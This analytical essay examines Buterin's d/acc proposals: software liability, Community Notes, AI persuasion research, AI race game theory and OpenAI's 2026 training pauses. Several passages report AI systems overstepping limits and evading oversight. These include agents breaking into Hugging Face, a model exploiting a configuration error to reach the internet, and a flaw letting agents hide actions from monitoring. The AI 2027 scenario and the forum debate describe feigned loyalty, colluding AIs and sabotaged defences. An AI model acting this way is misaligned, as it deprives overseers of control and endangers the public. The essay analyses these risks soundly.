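Owners have reasons to delay installing updates. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and a hospital or factory may prefer to test an update first. Automatic updating also gives the supplier power over every machine that accepts its updates. Prioritizing some flaws over others helps. The American cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to Hackaday, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws recorded in 2026 were on that list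 by mid-November. When CISA added an OpenSSH flaw on 9 November, federal agencies had three days to install the patch, but private companies had no such deadline.

### Buterin's liability proposals

Buterin wants the law to provide the missing incentive by making people pay for harm. In *d/acc* he considers four groups who might be liable when an AI causes damage.

He prefers liability for users, because they decide what the AI does. Liable users would demand tools that follow instructions closely and would avoid systems that might act on their own. Users may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, but he replies that an AI developer's average customer is neither, so developers would still have to offer products that customers could use without fear of being sued. Because this only partly answers the objection, he would also accept liability for deployers, who offer AI as a service,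 and for developers, who build it. Both have money and influence over how safe a model is. Neither kind of liability fits open-source models well, though he expects the most powerful models to be closed.

His most original proposal is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for instance by hacking it, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Such a takeover is no longer a remote possibility, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. Liability would give owners a strong reason to install patches and replace old machines, which would address the part of the exposure example that finding more flaws cannot. But owners can rarely inspect or repair the software, so a small clinic would pay for a large supplier's mistake.

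Liability also works poorly when the harm far exceeds the assets of whoever caused it. Suppose a company worth €20 million runs a 1 per cent risk of causing €1 billion of damage, and could halve the risk for €1 million. The precaution would save society €5 million on average. But the company can lose no more than €20 million, so the precaution would save it only €100,000 on average, and it has no financial reason to act. Compulsory insurance might narrow this gap if insurers could estimate the risk. Buterin adds that liability would not restrain militaries.

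### What European law requires

The European Union puts most of the burden on manufacturers. Buterin's list includes them only if they develop AI or own the equipment. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most commercial software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, they must also design new products securely and provide free security patches, normally for at least five years. Where practical, products must install these patches automatically unless the owner switches that off. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

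In the exposure example, the Act aims to move ordinary users from 30 days to 2. It does not require automatic updates where they might interrupt industrial operations. It also gives overloaded maintainers some help, because a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to them and share any patch it has written.

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost private data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. A missing security patch can make a product defective, and the manufacturer remains liable even if a hacker contributed to the harm. The manufacturer can avoid liability if it supplied a patch and the owner failed to install it. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the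 market after that date.

The directive therefore largely leaves out the liability that Buterin proposes for equipment owners. An owner who ignores a patch may lose a claim for compensation, but the directive does not make that owner pay other people harmed when an attacker uses the machine. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company that loses a month's business to an attack has to rely on contracts or other law. Both European laws exempt volunteers who write open-source software outside any commercial activity, which is sensible because the threat of lawsuits would probably drive many of them away.

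Mozilla and Microsoft have repaired many flaws with these tools, so critics of solutionism would be wrong to say that the tools do nothing. Critics could more reasonably argue that faster discovery can make matters worse for a time, wherever attackers learn of flaws before owners install the patches. Nobody has yet shown that the repairs of 2026 reduced the number of break-ins. There is little sign that the technology has displaced political action, since the EU adopted both laws before Mythos Preview existed. AI should make the duty to supply patches cheaper to meet, and so easier for governments to impose.

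Old equipment remains the hardest to fix. The Cyber Resilience Act's design and patching requirements generally do not apply to products sold before December 2027. If the maker of a factory controller has gone out of business, an AI may find a flaw and write a patch, but there may be no safe way to install it. The owner then has to disconnect the controller from the network or buy a new one.

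## Community Notes and the defence against false claims

Checking a correction to a political post is harder than testing whether a software patch removes a flaw, because the people judging the correction may already disagree about the subject. Buterin favours Community Notes for such disputes. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and X (formerly Twitter) displays only those approved by people who usually disagree with one another.

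### How the algorithm finds agreement

Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that any large group could exploit by voting together. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm that replaced this rule.

The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, without using their party affiliation. Meta's *Community Notes* illustrates this with three football fans. Alex and Harshita find the same five notes helpful, while Maria finds all five unhelpful. If all three later find a sixth note helpful, Alex and Harshita's agreement is unsurprising, but Maria's is a sign that the note has wider appeal.

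The model predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is the individual rater's leniency. f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the viewpoint the note appeals to. Their product raises the prediction when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. i_n is the note's general helpfulness. A computer adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, and i_n becomes the note's score. In the published version, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear.

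Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater is equally lenient (i_u = 0), and the raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. The first camp has 80 raters and the second has 20.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| First camp calling it helpful | 100% | 65% |
| Second camp calling it helpful | 10% | 65% |
| All raters calling it helpful | 82% | 65% |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note's score (i_n) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
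| Outcome | Hidden | Displayed |

Note A would win a simple vote because the larger camp strongly supports it. The model attributes much of that support to viewpoint, which adds 0.45 in the first camp (0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1) and subtracts 0.45 in the second (0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1). Neither camp is enthusiastic about Note B, but it appeals to both equally and passes.

If only the first camp has rated a note, and they all call it helpful, i_n and f_n must add up to 0.8. Many pairs of numbers do, so to choose among them the model penalises large values, and it penalises i_n five times as heavily as f_n. The pair with the smallest total penalty is a viewpoint (f_n) of about 0.67 and a score (i_n) of only 0.13, so the note stays hidden until someone from the other camp supports it.

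After a first round, the algorithm removes raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66 per cent of the provisional verdicts, as well as those who wrote too many poor notes. It then repeats the calculation. In the trial, these filters removed about half of the raters. They exclude careless and malicious people, but also some who disagree with the majority for good reasons.

X now runs several versions of this core model on different subsets of the ratings, according to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the public documentation. If unexpectedly many raters call a note incorrect, it must clear a higher threshold and can fail altogether. X has also tested a different scoring model that might display many more notes.

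### Few notes, and late ones

Most Community Notes are never shown to the public. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found that 87.9 per cent never got enough votes for any verdict, so fewer than one in eight can have been shown. The share of misleading posts that receive a public note may be higher, because several people often write notes on the same post.

The notes that do appear come late, given that most people who see a post see it in its first few hours. The median time from a misleading health post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and voting took another 7.2 hours. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission from the non-profit research group ISD, reports a broadly similar median delay of more than 15 hours before a helpful note appears.

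Readers who do see a note are less likely to agree with the misleading post or spread it. In April 2022 Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed its users, showing some of them misleading posts with notes and others the same posts without notes. Those who saw a note were 26 per cent less likely to agree with the post's claim, and the effect was about as large for Republicans as for Democrats. The company then ran a randomised test during ordinary use of the site. People who could see the notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the annotated posts.

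*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), which covers the system's first four years, cites a larger effect of nearly 50 per cent fewer reposts once a post has a note. The two results may be compatible, because Twitter measured the behaviour of individual readers, while the later research counted a post's total reposts. If each reader is 30 per cent less likely to pass a post on, only 49 per cent of the usual reposts (0.7 × 0.7) remain after two rounds of sharing.

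Neither figure measures how much notes reduce misinformation on X as a whole. The overall reduction also depends on how many misleading posts get a note and how many of their reposts are still to come when it appears. The table is based on two assumptions: all misleading posts would be equally popular without notes, and a note halves later reposts.

| Misleading posts that get a note | Reposts still to come | Reduction in all reposts of misleading posts |
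|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 60% | 3% |
| 30% | 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 60% | 9% |

A note can therefore be highly effective on the post that carries it even if the system barely changes the total spread of false claims. This explains much of the apparent disagreement between studies, and weak comparisons explain some of the rest. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in 2024 that misleading posts about the American presidential election spread 13 times faster without a note than with one. But posts with and without notes can differ in many other ways, so the notes may account for only part of that gap.

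Researchers have also asked whether a public correction makes users more careful about what they post. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 29,049 misleading posts that displayed a note with 28,886 similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. The corrected users did not detectably reduce their misleading posting afterwards. This is a good comparison because someone had objected to the posts in both groups, but it cannot rule out a small effect.

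### Notes written by machines

People usually spot the falsehoods long before a note appears. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that more than 99 per cent of posts with displayed notes had received a fact-checking reply before anyone wrote the first note. Such replies are common under other posts too, so the number of replies is a better warning sign than a single reply. By the time a first note would typically appear, posts that later carried a note had an average of 70 fact-checking replies, compared with about 9 for posts that never received a note.

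An AI system could turn such replies into a draft note within seconds. X already lets AI programs propose notes, mainly on posts where users have requested one, and has added a feature in which an AI writes a draft and contributors improve it. People still decide which notes appear, by rating them.

Even if an AI wrote every health note instantly, the seven hours of voting would remain. Voting might even take longer, because more drafts would compete for the same volunteers, much as AI-generated bug reports have overloaded the maintainers of open-source software. *Beyond the Crowd* proposes using language models to help evaluate notes faster too. That would save time, but readers trust a verdict partly because people with different views reached it. If developers reward an AI for winning approval from both camps, it will also learn to write notes that both camps like, which may not be the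 most accurate ones.

### What a correction leaves unsettled

Morozov would first ask whether inaccurate posts are the problem. People may share a false story because they already distrust the government or dislike the other party, in which case correcting the story doesn't change how they feel.

Twitter's own survey offers some support for this. Notes made people less likely to agree with a post's specific claim but had no significant effect on whether they called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that many readers accepted the correction but still felt that the post expressed a larger truth. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reports that displaying a note also increases anger in the replies by 13.2 per cent and moral outrage by 16 per cent. Some of that may be justified anger at having been misled. The same work reports that exposure to notes makes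 users' own writing more reliable and less extreme.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites evidence that contributors are more likely to write critical notes on posts by political opponents and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. The algorithm is meant to correct for this bias, which it does by withholding notes. Where the two camps have no common ground, every note is like Note A in the example, and X displays none of them. The false post then stays up uncorrected, and some readers may take the absence of a note as a sign that the post is true.

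ISD calls this a paradox of consensus. Showing more notes on controversial subjects might erode people's trust in the system, so it may be unable to both keep that trust and deal with the most divisive posts. X could lower the 0.40 threshold, but it would then publish notes that one camp regards as propaganda.

Requiring support from both camps also gives each a near-veto. If members of the second camp organised to reduce their approval of Note B from 65 to 25 per cent, its score would fall from 0.45 to 0.25 and the note would disappear. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes one such attempt. An account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note refuting it earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the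 note lost its status after about a day. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused this, but the journal found at least twenty similar appeals. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithm on simulated ratings and found that it suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes and was highly sensitive to biased raters.

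### Correcting claims without an arbiter

The best defence of Community Notes is that its bridging rule lets X avoid appointing anyone as the arbiter of truth. A platform can instead employ people to decide what is true, or pay professional fact-checkers, but Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70 per cent of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. A correction may not persuade readers who consider its source hostile. X also publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can check the results.

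Requiring agreement across political divides works better than one might expect. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the system's creators recall that when they tested early designs on posts about Covid, Nancy Pelosi and Donald Trump, people across the political spectrum liked short, specific corrections, even of public figures they supported. Republicans later found the notes chosen by the bridging algorithm about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful. Even so, nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

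The system therefore does well at the limited task of correcting falsehoods that both camps are prepared to recognise, such as an old photograph presented as new. Hardly anyone disputes the criteria for success at this task, so Morozov's objection has little force against this use. It has much more force against the hope that notes will help a divided public reach agreement, because the algorithm can only find agreement that already exists.

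Other companies have copied the idea. Meta adds notes to posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when contributors who normally disagree find them helpful, though Meta's *Helpful Community Notes* lists the feature as available only in the United States. TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features. Meta introduced its notes to replace its American fact-checking programme, one of the clearer examples of a cheap technological fix displacing a more expensive institution. Whether the public is worse off depends on how many false posts each method reaches and how quickly, and a comparison would have to count the people who ignored the fact-checkers.

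### Wei Dai's asymmetry

Community Notes deals with false statements in public posts, but the computer engineer Wei Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* is about AI systems that try to change what people value. Dai argues that attackers have a natural advantage. An AI can learn to manipulate someone by trial and error because it can easily check whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act in the attacker's interest. An AI defender has no such test, because it would have to separate manipulation from useful information and honest argument, and nobody knows how to draw that line. People could protect themselves by cutting off all contact with others, but they would also lose the conversations through which they develop morally.

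Dai sees a second imbalance. An AI that serves a simple goal can work out exactly what to make people believe, so its job is easier than that of an AI protecting someone with complicated and uncertain values. He later raised this in reply to Buterin's 2023 essay. If he is right, better AI would make this part of d/acc harder, because attack would improve faster than defence.

The best evidence on the attacking side comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further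 than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a fourth experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when the AI tried to persuade them than when professional fundraisers did.

This fits Dai's account of attack. The researchers could measure persuasion in points and gave the AI models only a written strategy, so training models to persuade might make them stronger. The debaters, by contrast, improved little after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. Listeners defended themselves poorly, since their sense of having been lied to had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the persuader's claims were false.

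The AI won largely because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. There is weaker support for the popular fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring messages to each person's psychology. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises conflicting findings. One study found that tailoring helped significantly, and another found only small effects.

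Limiting the speed and length of an AI's messages would remove its edge over expert humans without anyone having to define manipulation. But the limit would also slow down honest AI tutors, and an AI at human speed would still match champion debaters in as many simultaneous conversations as its owner could pay for. Defenders can also check facts automatically, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with software that extracted each claim and searched the web for evidence. But true claims persuade about as well as false ones, and a one-sided case built entirely from true statements would pass every check. Dai's objection still applies to such a case, because there is no agreed test for when it becomes manipulation.

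The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to transform anyone's political views. Nobody has yet measured the effect of hundreds of conversations, and none of these experiments tried to change participants' basic values or gave them an AI to defend them against persuasion.

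Community Notes could do little about such conversations, because each one is private and different, so there is no common post for a crowd to rate. According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), contributors cannot attach Meta's notes to private messages or advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy it. AI companies would then be responsible for deciding what their systems may claim, which is the kind of central authority that Community Notes lets a platform avoid.

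## The race to build more powerful AI

Vaccines, air filters and software patches protect people once somebody has made them and put them into use. The race between frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that build the most capable AI systems, differs because the danger comes from the developers' own work. The direct remedy is for them to delay some of that work or not do it at all. But each would gain by pressing ahead while the others held back, so the remedy depends on mutual restraint.

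### When defences would come too late

In *d/acc*, Buterin reports that the most compelling argument against his first essay on d/acc came from people who work on AI safety. They accepted that the world could build all his defences if strong AI were fifty years away. But they thought AI with general human abilities might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, defenders would run out of time unless someone also slowed the dangerous work. Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered no strategy for slowing it beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

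Buterin proposed liability rules and a chip pause in 2025 to fill this gap, but he remained wary of regulation for two reasons. First, rules go out of date. A failed Californian bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Second, governments usually exempt their own armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence. Such gaps in regulation matter more in a race because a developer outside the rules can overtake those that obey them.

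### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

Buterin returned to the subject in July 2025, in response to a scenario called *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published it that April with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain builds superhuman AI by 2027. In one of the two endings, the company does not slow down to check whether its AI is trustworthy because it fears losing to China. The AI only pretends to be loyal, and in 2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them and kills nearly everyone.

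In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin expects AI to advance more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, but he sets that aside and questions how the scenario ends. In the scenario, the strongest AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are, although medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

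Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Someone with measles infects up to about 18 people in a population without immunity, so even measles would barely keep spreading. A factor of 4 means that clean air prevents 75 per cent of infections, far more than the care-home trials suggest, but Buterin is assuming the much better technology of the scenario. He also doesn't need a perfect defence, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a strong position.

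Buterin's defences work only if the AI does not control all the police and armed forces, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not persuade people that they have no need to defend themselves. To meet the last condition, he wants people to have their own AI that runs locally and is loyal to them. In a short time it might reach only politicians, officials and some programmers, but he thinks that could be enough. They would then have a slightly less intelligent adviser to help them resist a superintelligent persuader.

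He still wants to slow superintelligence down, and he favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and even less risky in thirty. He also rejects the idea that American laboratories must race to beat China. If an AI far ahead of all others is itself a danger, helping the leader pull further ahead may make everyone less safe.

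### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong with his own comments. He agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defence, that building a single dominant AI is not the only way forward, and that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers where possible. But he argued that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is not feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, so the most powerful AI at any given time has to be trustworthy.

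His main objection is that nobody in the scenario could build the defences. OpenBrain wrongly believes that it has made its AI loyal, and no rival with comparable technology has made a loyal AI either. Kokotajlo imagines that by 2028 the leading companies will have absorbed, joined or crushed their competitors. Abram Demski made the point most directly in the same discussion, arguing that the defensive technologies would come from AI and that the best AIs would all be on the same side. If a defence would hinder a takeover, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

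Tom Davidson, another participant, thought people might notice. OpenBrain's staff could separately ask the AI and human experts for the fifty most promising defences. If only the experts came up with a great idea, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could list the ten best things OpenAI might do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and quite possibly the company would be doing none of them. People would still disagree about whether it was malicious or just had other priorities.

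Lukas Finnveden objected that a company has much more influence over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo granted that a company whose whole staff distrusted the AI would be in a different position, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trusted it and worried about competitors, terrorists and China. This seems the most important point in the exchange, because leaders who fear a rival have a reason to stop looking for faults in their own AI, and a race can therefore weaken a defence before anybody attacks.

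They also disagreed about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would be too late to stop it. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Davidson answered that six months is short compared with the years it takes to build physical infrastructure. His argument is convincing for an attack that requires armies of robots, but less so for one that requires only software.

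Several competing AIs might not be enough either. Finnveden suggested that untrustworthy AIs could join forces against people and share the gains. Davidson asked why one AI would not betray the others to make a deal with humans, who can use courts and contracts to make their promises believable. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough. No evidence yet can settle this. Kokotajlo asked Buterin and Davidson each to write their own scenario, and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the loyal advisers, and when.

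Buterin agrees that defence becomes unrealistic once one developer is far ahead, so his hopes depend on other developers staying close behind. But developers have the most reason to race when they are closely matched.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race. If only one races, it gains 6 units and its rival loses 6. If both race, these effects cancel out. Each racer also adds an expected loss of c to both developers, because a disaster would hurt them equally. Racing therefore changes a developer's own result by 6 − c, whatever its rival does, so a developer does better by racing whenever c is below 6. The table gives the results for two values of c, with and without a defence that halves the expected loss.

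| Expected loss per racer (c) | Private gain from racing (6 − c) | Who races | Each developer ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Both | −10 |
| 2.5 (5 with the defence) | 3.5 | Both | −5 |
| 7 | −1 | Neither | 0 |
| 3.5 (7 with the defence) | 2.5 | Both | −7 |

With c = 5, a developer that raced alone would end at 1 and its rival at −11. Both therefore race and each loses 10, although both would be better off if neither raced. The defence is worth having in this case because it halves their losses. But as in the earlier example of three countries, partial protection also raises the penalty needed to enforce restraint, here from just above 1 to just above 3.5.

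With c = 7, the danger is so great that neither developer wants to race, even if the other does. The defence makes racing attractive again, so each developer loses 7 instead of nothing, even if nobody misuses the defence. To avoid this loss, the developers would have to agree on restraint before the defence arrived, or the defence would have to remove nearly all of the danger.

Much of the debate about racing is over how large c is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that a government, usually the American one, should put being the first to reach human-level AI above other aims, try to slow its competitors, and avoid rules that slow its own developers. The paper argues that this is a mistake even by the standard of national self-interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a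 moratorium on superintelligence. In the game, that would require a c above 6.

According to *d/acc*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits on its computing. Buterin objects that this could combine the faults of a race with those of central control. He would rather limit everyone equally.

Small disagreements about the danger can decide whether developers race, because c is a probability multiplied by a loss. If each developer would lose 100 units in a disaster, racing is worthwhile when each racer adds 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, but not when each adds 7. Nobody can estimate such a risk to within two percentage points. Restraint therefore depends on the developer with the lowest estimate. If one developer believes the lower figure and the other the higher, the first will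 race, and the second will bear the added risk even if it holds back.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, a developer gains only what its rival loses, so even if racing carried no risk, both would race and end at 0, where they started. Real AI also benefits people who do not build it, which is a large part of Buterin's case for progress. If each racer's work also brought a benefit of 4 to both developers, and c were 5, both would race. Each would end at −2 without the defence but at 3 with it, which is better than the 0 each would have if neither raced.

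In the game, the second racer also adds at least as much danger as the first. In reality, a second reckless developer may not make the world much more dangerous. If the first racer adds an expected loss of 7 and the second adds only 3, there are two stable situations. When neither developer is racing, neither has a reason to start, because racing alone brings 6 − 7 = −1. When both are racing, neither has a reason to stop, because each ends at −10 but would end at −13 if it stopped alone. The outcome therefore depends on what each expects the other to do.

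If the second racer added no danger, a developer would gain 6 by joining its rival's race, however terrible the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more elaborate model with a similar result. In that model, the winner gains a sizeable advantage, the players share the catastrophe, and they race no matter how large it is.

Developers can choose how carefully to work as well as whether to race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and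 each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster leaves everyone with 0.

If the leading team is ahead in capability by d and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − d. The second team would then get about s − d on average, compared with (1 − e) × s if it let the leader win. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than d/e, so d/e is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead (d) of 0.1 and an enmity (e) of 1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces this to 80 per cent. If the lead also increases to 0.3, the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

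Buterin wants several developers to stay close together so that nobody dominates, but in this model a leader with close rivals can hardly slow down for safety without being overtaken. If researchers halved the delay that safety measures cause, the leader could take twice as many for the same delay. Technical work of this kind therefore eases the pressure of the race, whereas reducing the harm from unsafe AI may add to it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, so openness about who is ahead could make things worse, though openness about safety measures may be useful.

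Some models of the AI race do not assume that a disaster would harm everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that careful developers pay more and move more slowly, but that only those who ignore safety bear the risk. This would describe a global catastrophe poorly, though it fits a company that fears lawsuits or losing its customers.

### Weinberg's bomb and the missile treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. The hydrogen bomb was the most ambitious technological fix that Weinberg described in 1966. He argued that religious teachers had failed to end war by urging people to be good, but the bomb had left leaders with no rational alternative to peace. Whoever struck first still had a great advantage, so he proposed using more technology to make this peace more stable. Civil defence, such as shelters, would reduce the damage from an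 attack and help deter irresponsible leaders from starting one.

Six years later the two governments took the opposite approach to another kind of defence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, they strictly limited the systems that each could build to shoot down incoming missiles. Deborah Shapley explains in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980) that a country without such defences cannot escape retaliation, so starting a nuclear war would lead to its own destruction.

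Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, a surprise attack by either can destroy 90 per cent of the other's warheads, and one side has a shield that can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, since 900 warheads get through. But if the shield's owner attacks first, the enemy has only 100 warheads left to retaliate with, and the shield can stop them all. The enemy can foresee this, so it may build more warheads or prepare to launch them at the first warning, which puts both sides in more danger than before.

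Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this trap in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, a state's efforts to protect itself make other states less secure, even if it has no wish to attack them. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Buterin concentrates on the first condition. A missile shield raises the second, because it is hard to classify as defensive or offensive: it protects its owner from attack, but also from retaliation if the owner attacks first. Weinberg's shelters could also have alarmed other states, since a government that suddenly moved its people underground might be preparing to strike.

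Most of Buterin's defences pass this test better than a missile shield. An air filter in a school doesn't threaten other countries. A state that secretly vaccinated its people against a virus it had made would be much more alarming, which is a good reason for Buterin's insistence on open designs. The most powerful AI is the hardest case, because even a developer that sincerely wants a stronger model to protect itself from a rival's cannot easily prove that it will never use the model to attack.

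The treaty's critics also had serious arguments. The treaty deliberately left whole populations exposed, and the threat of retaliation cannot prevent an accidental launch or restrain a leader who does not care about the consequences. President Reagan proposed a large missile-defence programme in 1983 and later offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union. A shared shield would have been less threatening, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not believe he would share it.

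Limiting missile shields did not end the arms race either. Shapley recounts in Daedalus that the United States first justified putting several warheads on one missile as a way to get through a future Soviet shield. American negotiators did not try to ban such missiles in 1972, because the United States was ahead in them. The Soviet Union deployed its own in 1975, and President Carter soon pressed for a $40 billion scheme to keep American missiles mobile so they could survive an attack. Shapley thinks American restraint might have stopped or delayed all this.

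Shapley also doubts that rivalry explains most weapons. Engineers and military bureaucracies on both sides kept improving what they had, often without regard to the enemy. The Soviet MiG-25 aircraft was a cautious development of earlier Soviet prototypes, though many Americans assumed it was a response to an American bomber. If AI companies behave in the same way, calming the rivalry between them would slow them less than the game suggests. She adds that missile shields looked impractical in 1972, so the two governments gave up something that might not have worked. Developers would find it harder to give up an AI that works very well.

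The treaty ended in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw. He argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War and prevented Americans from defending themselves against terrorists and smaller hostile states. The United States later installed a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a full Russian attack. Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, an agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. Both countries kept reducing their deployed warheads for years, so the withdrawal did not set off an immediate arms race, but in 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as answers to American missile defence.

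This history fits Buterin's view that restraint can work for a while but not forever. But the treaty lasted thirty years, and he himself thinks a delay that long would make superintelligence much less risky.

### What developers did alone in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 without waiting for its competitors to do the same. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Axios reported that this pause lasted two weeks and applied to training that prepares models for release. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier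 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the second pause to test its own defences. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their confined environments, and the company repaired the flaws they found before it resumed training. Buterin wants a longer pause to achieve the same thing on a larger scale. Outsiders could check only part of the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

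OpenAI could do all of this alone because it had good reasons of its own. A company whose AI breaks into other people's systems risks lawsuits and lost business, so OpenAI itself bore part of the risk, as in *To regulate or not*. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses also delayed it only briefly, since eleven days is about an eighth of the three-month gap that Kokotajlo discusses. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop to repair its own systems, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

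### What needed the others' agreement

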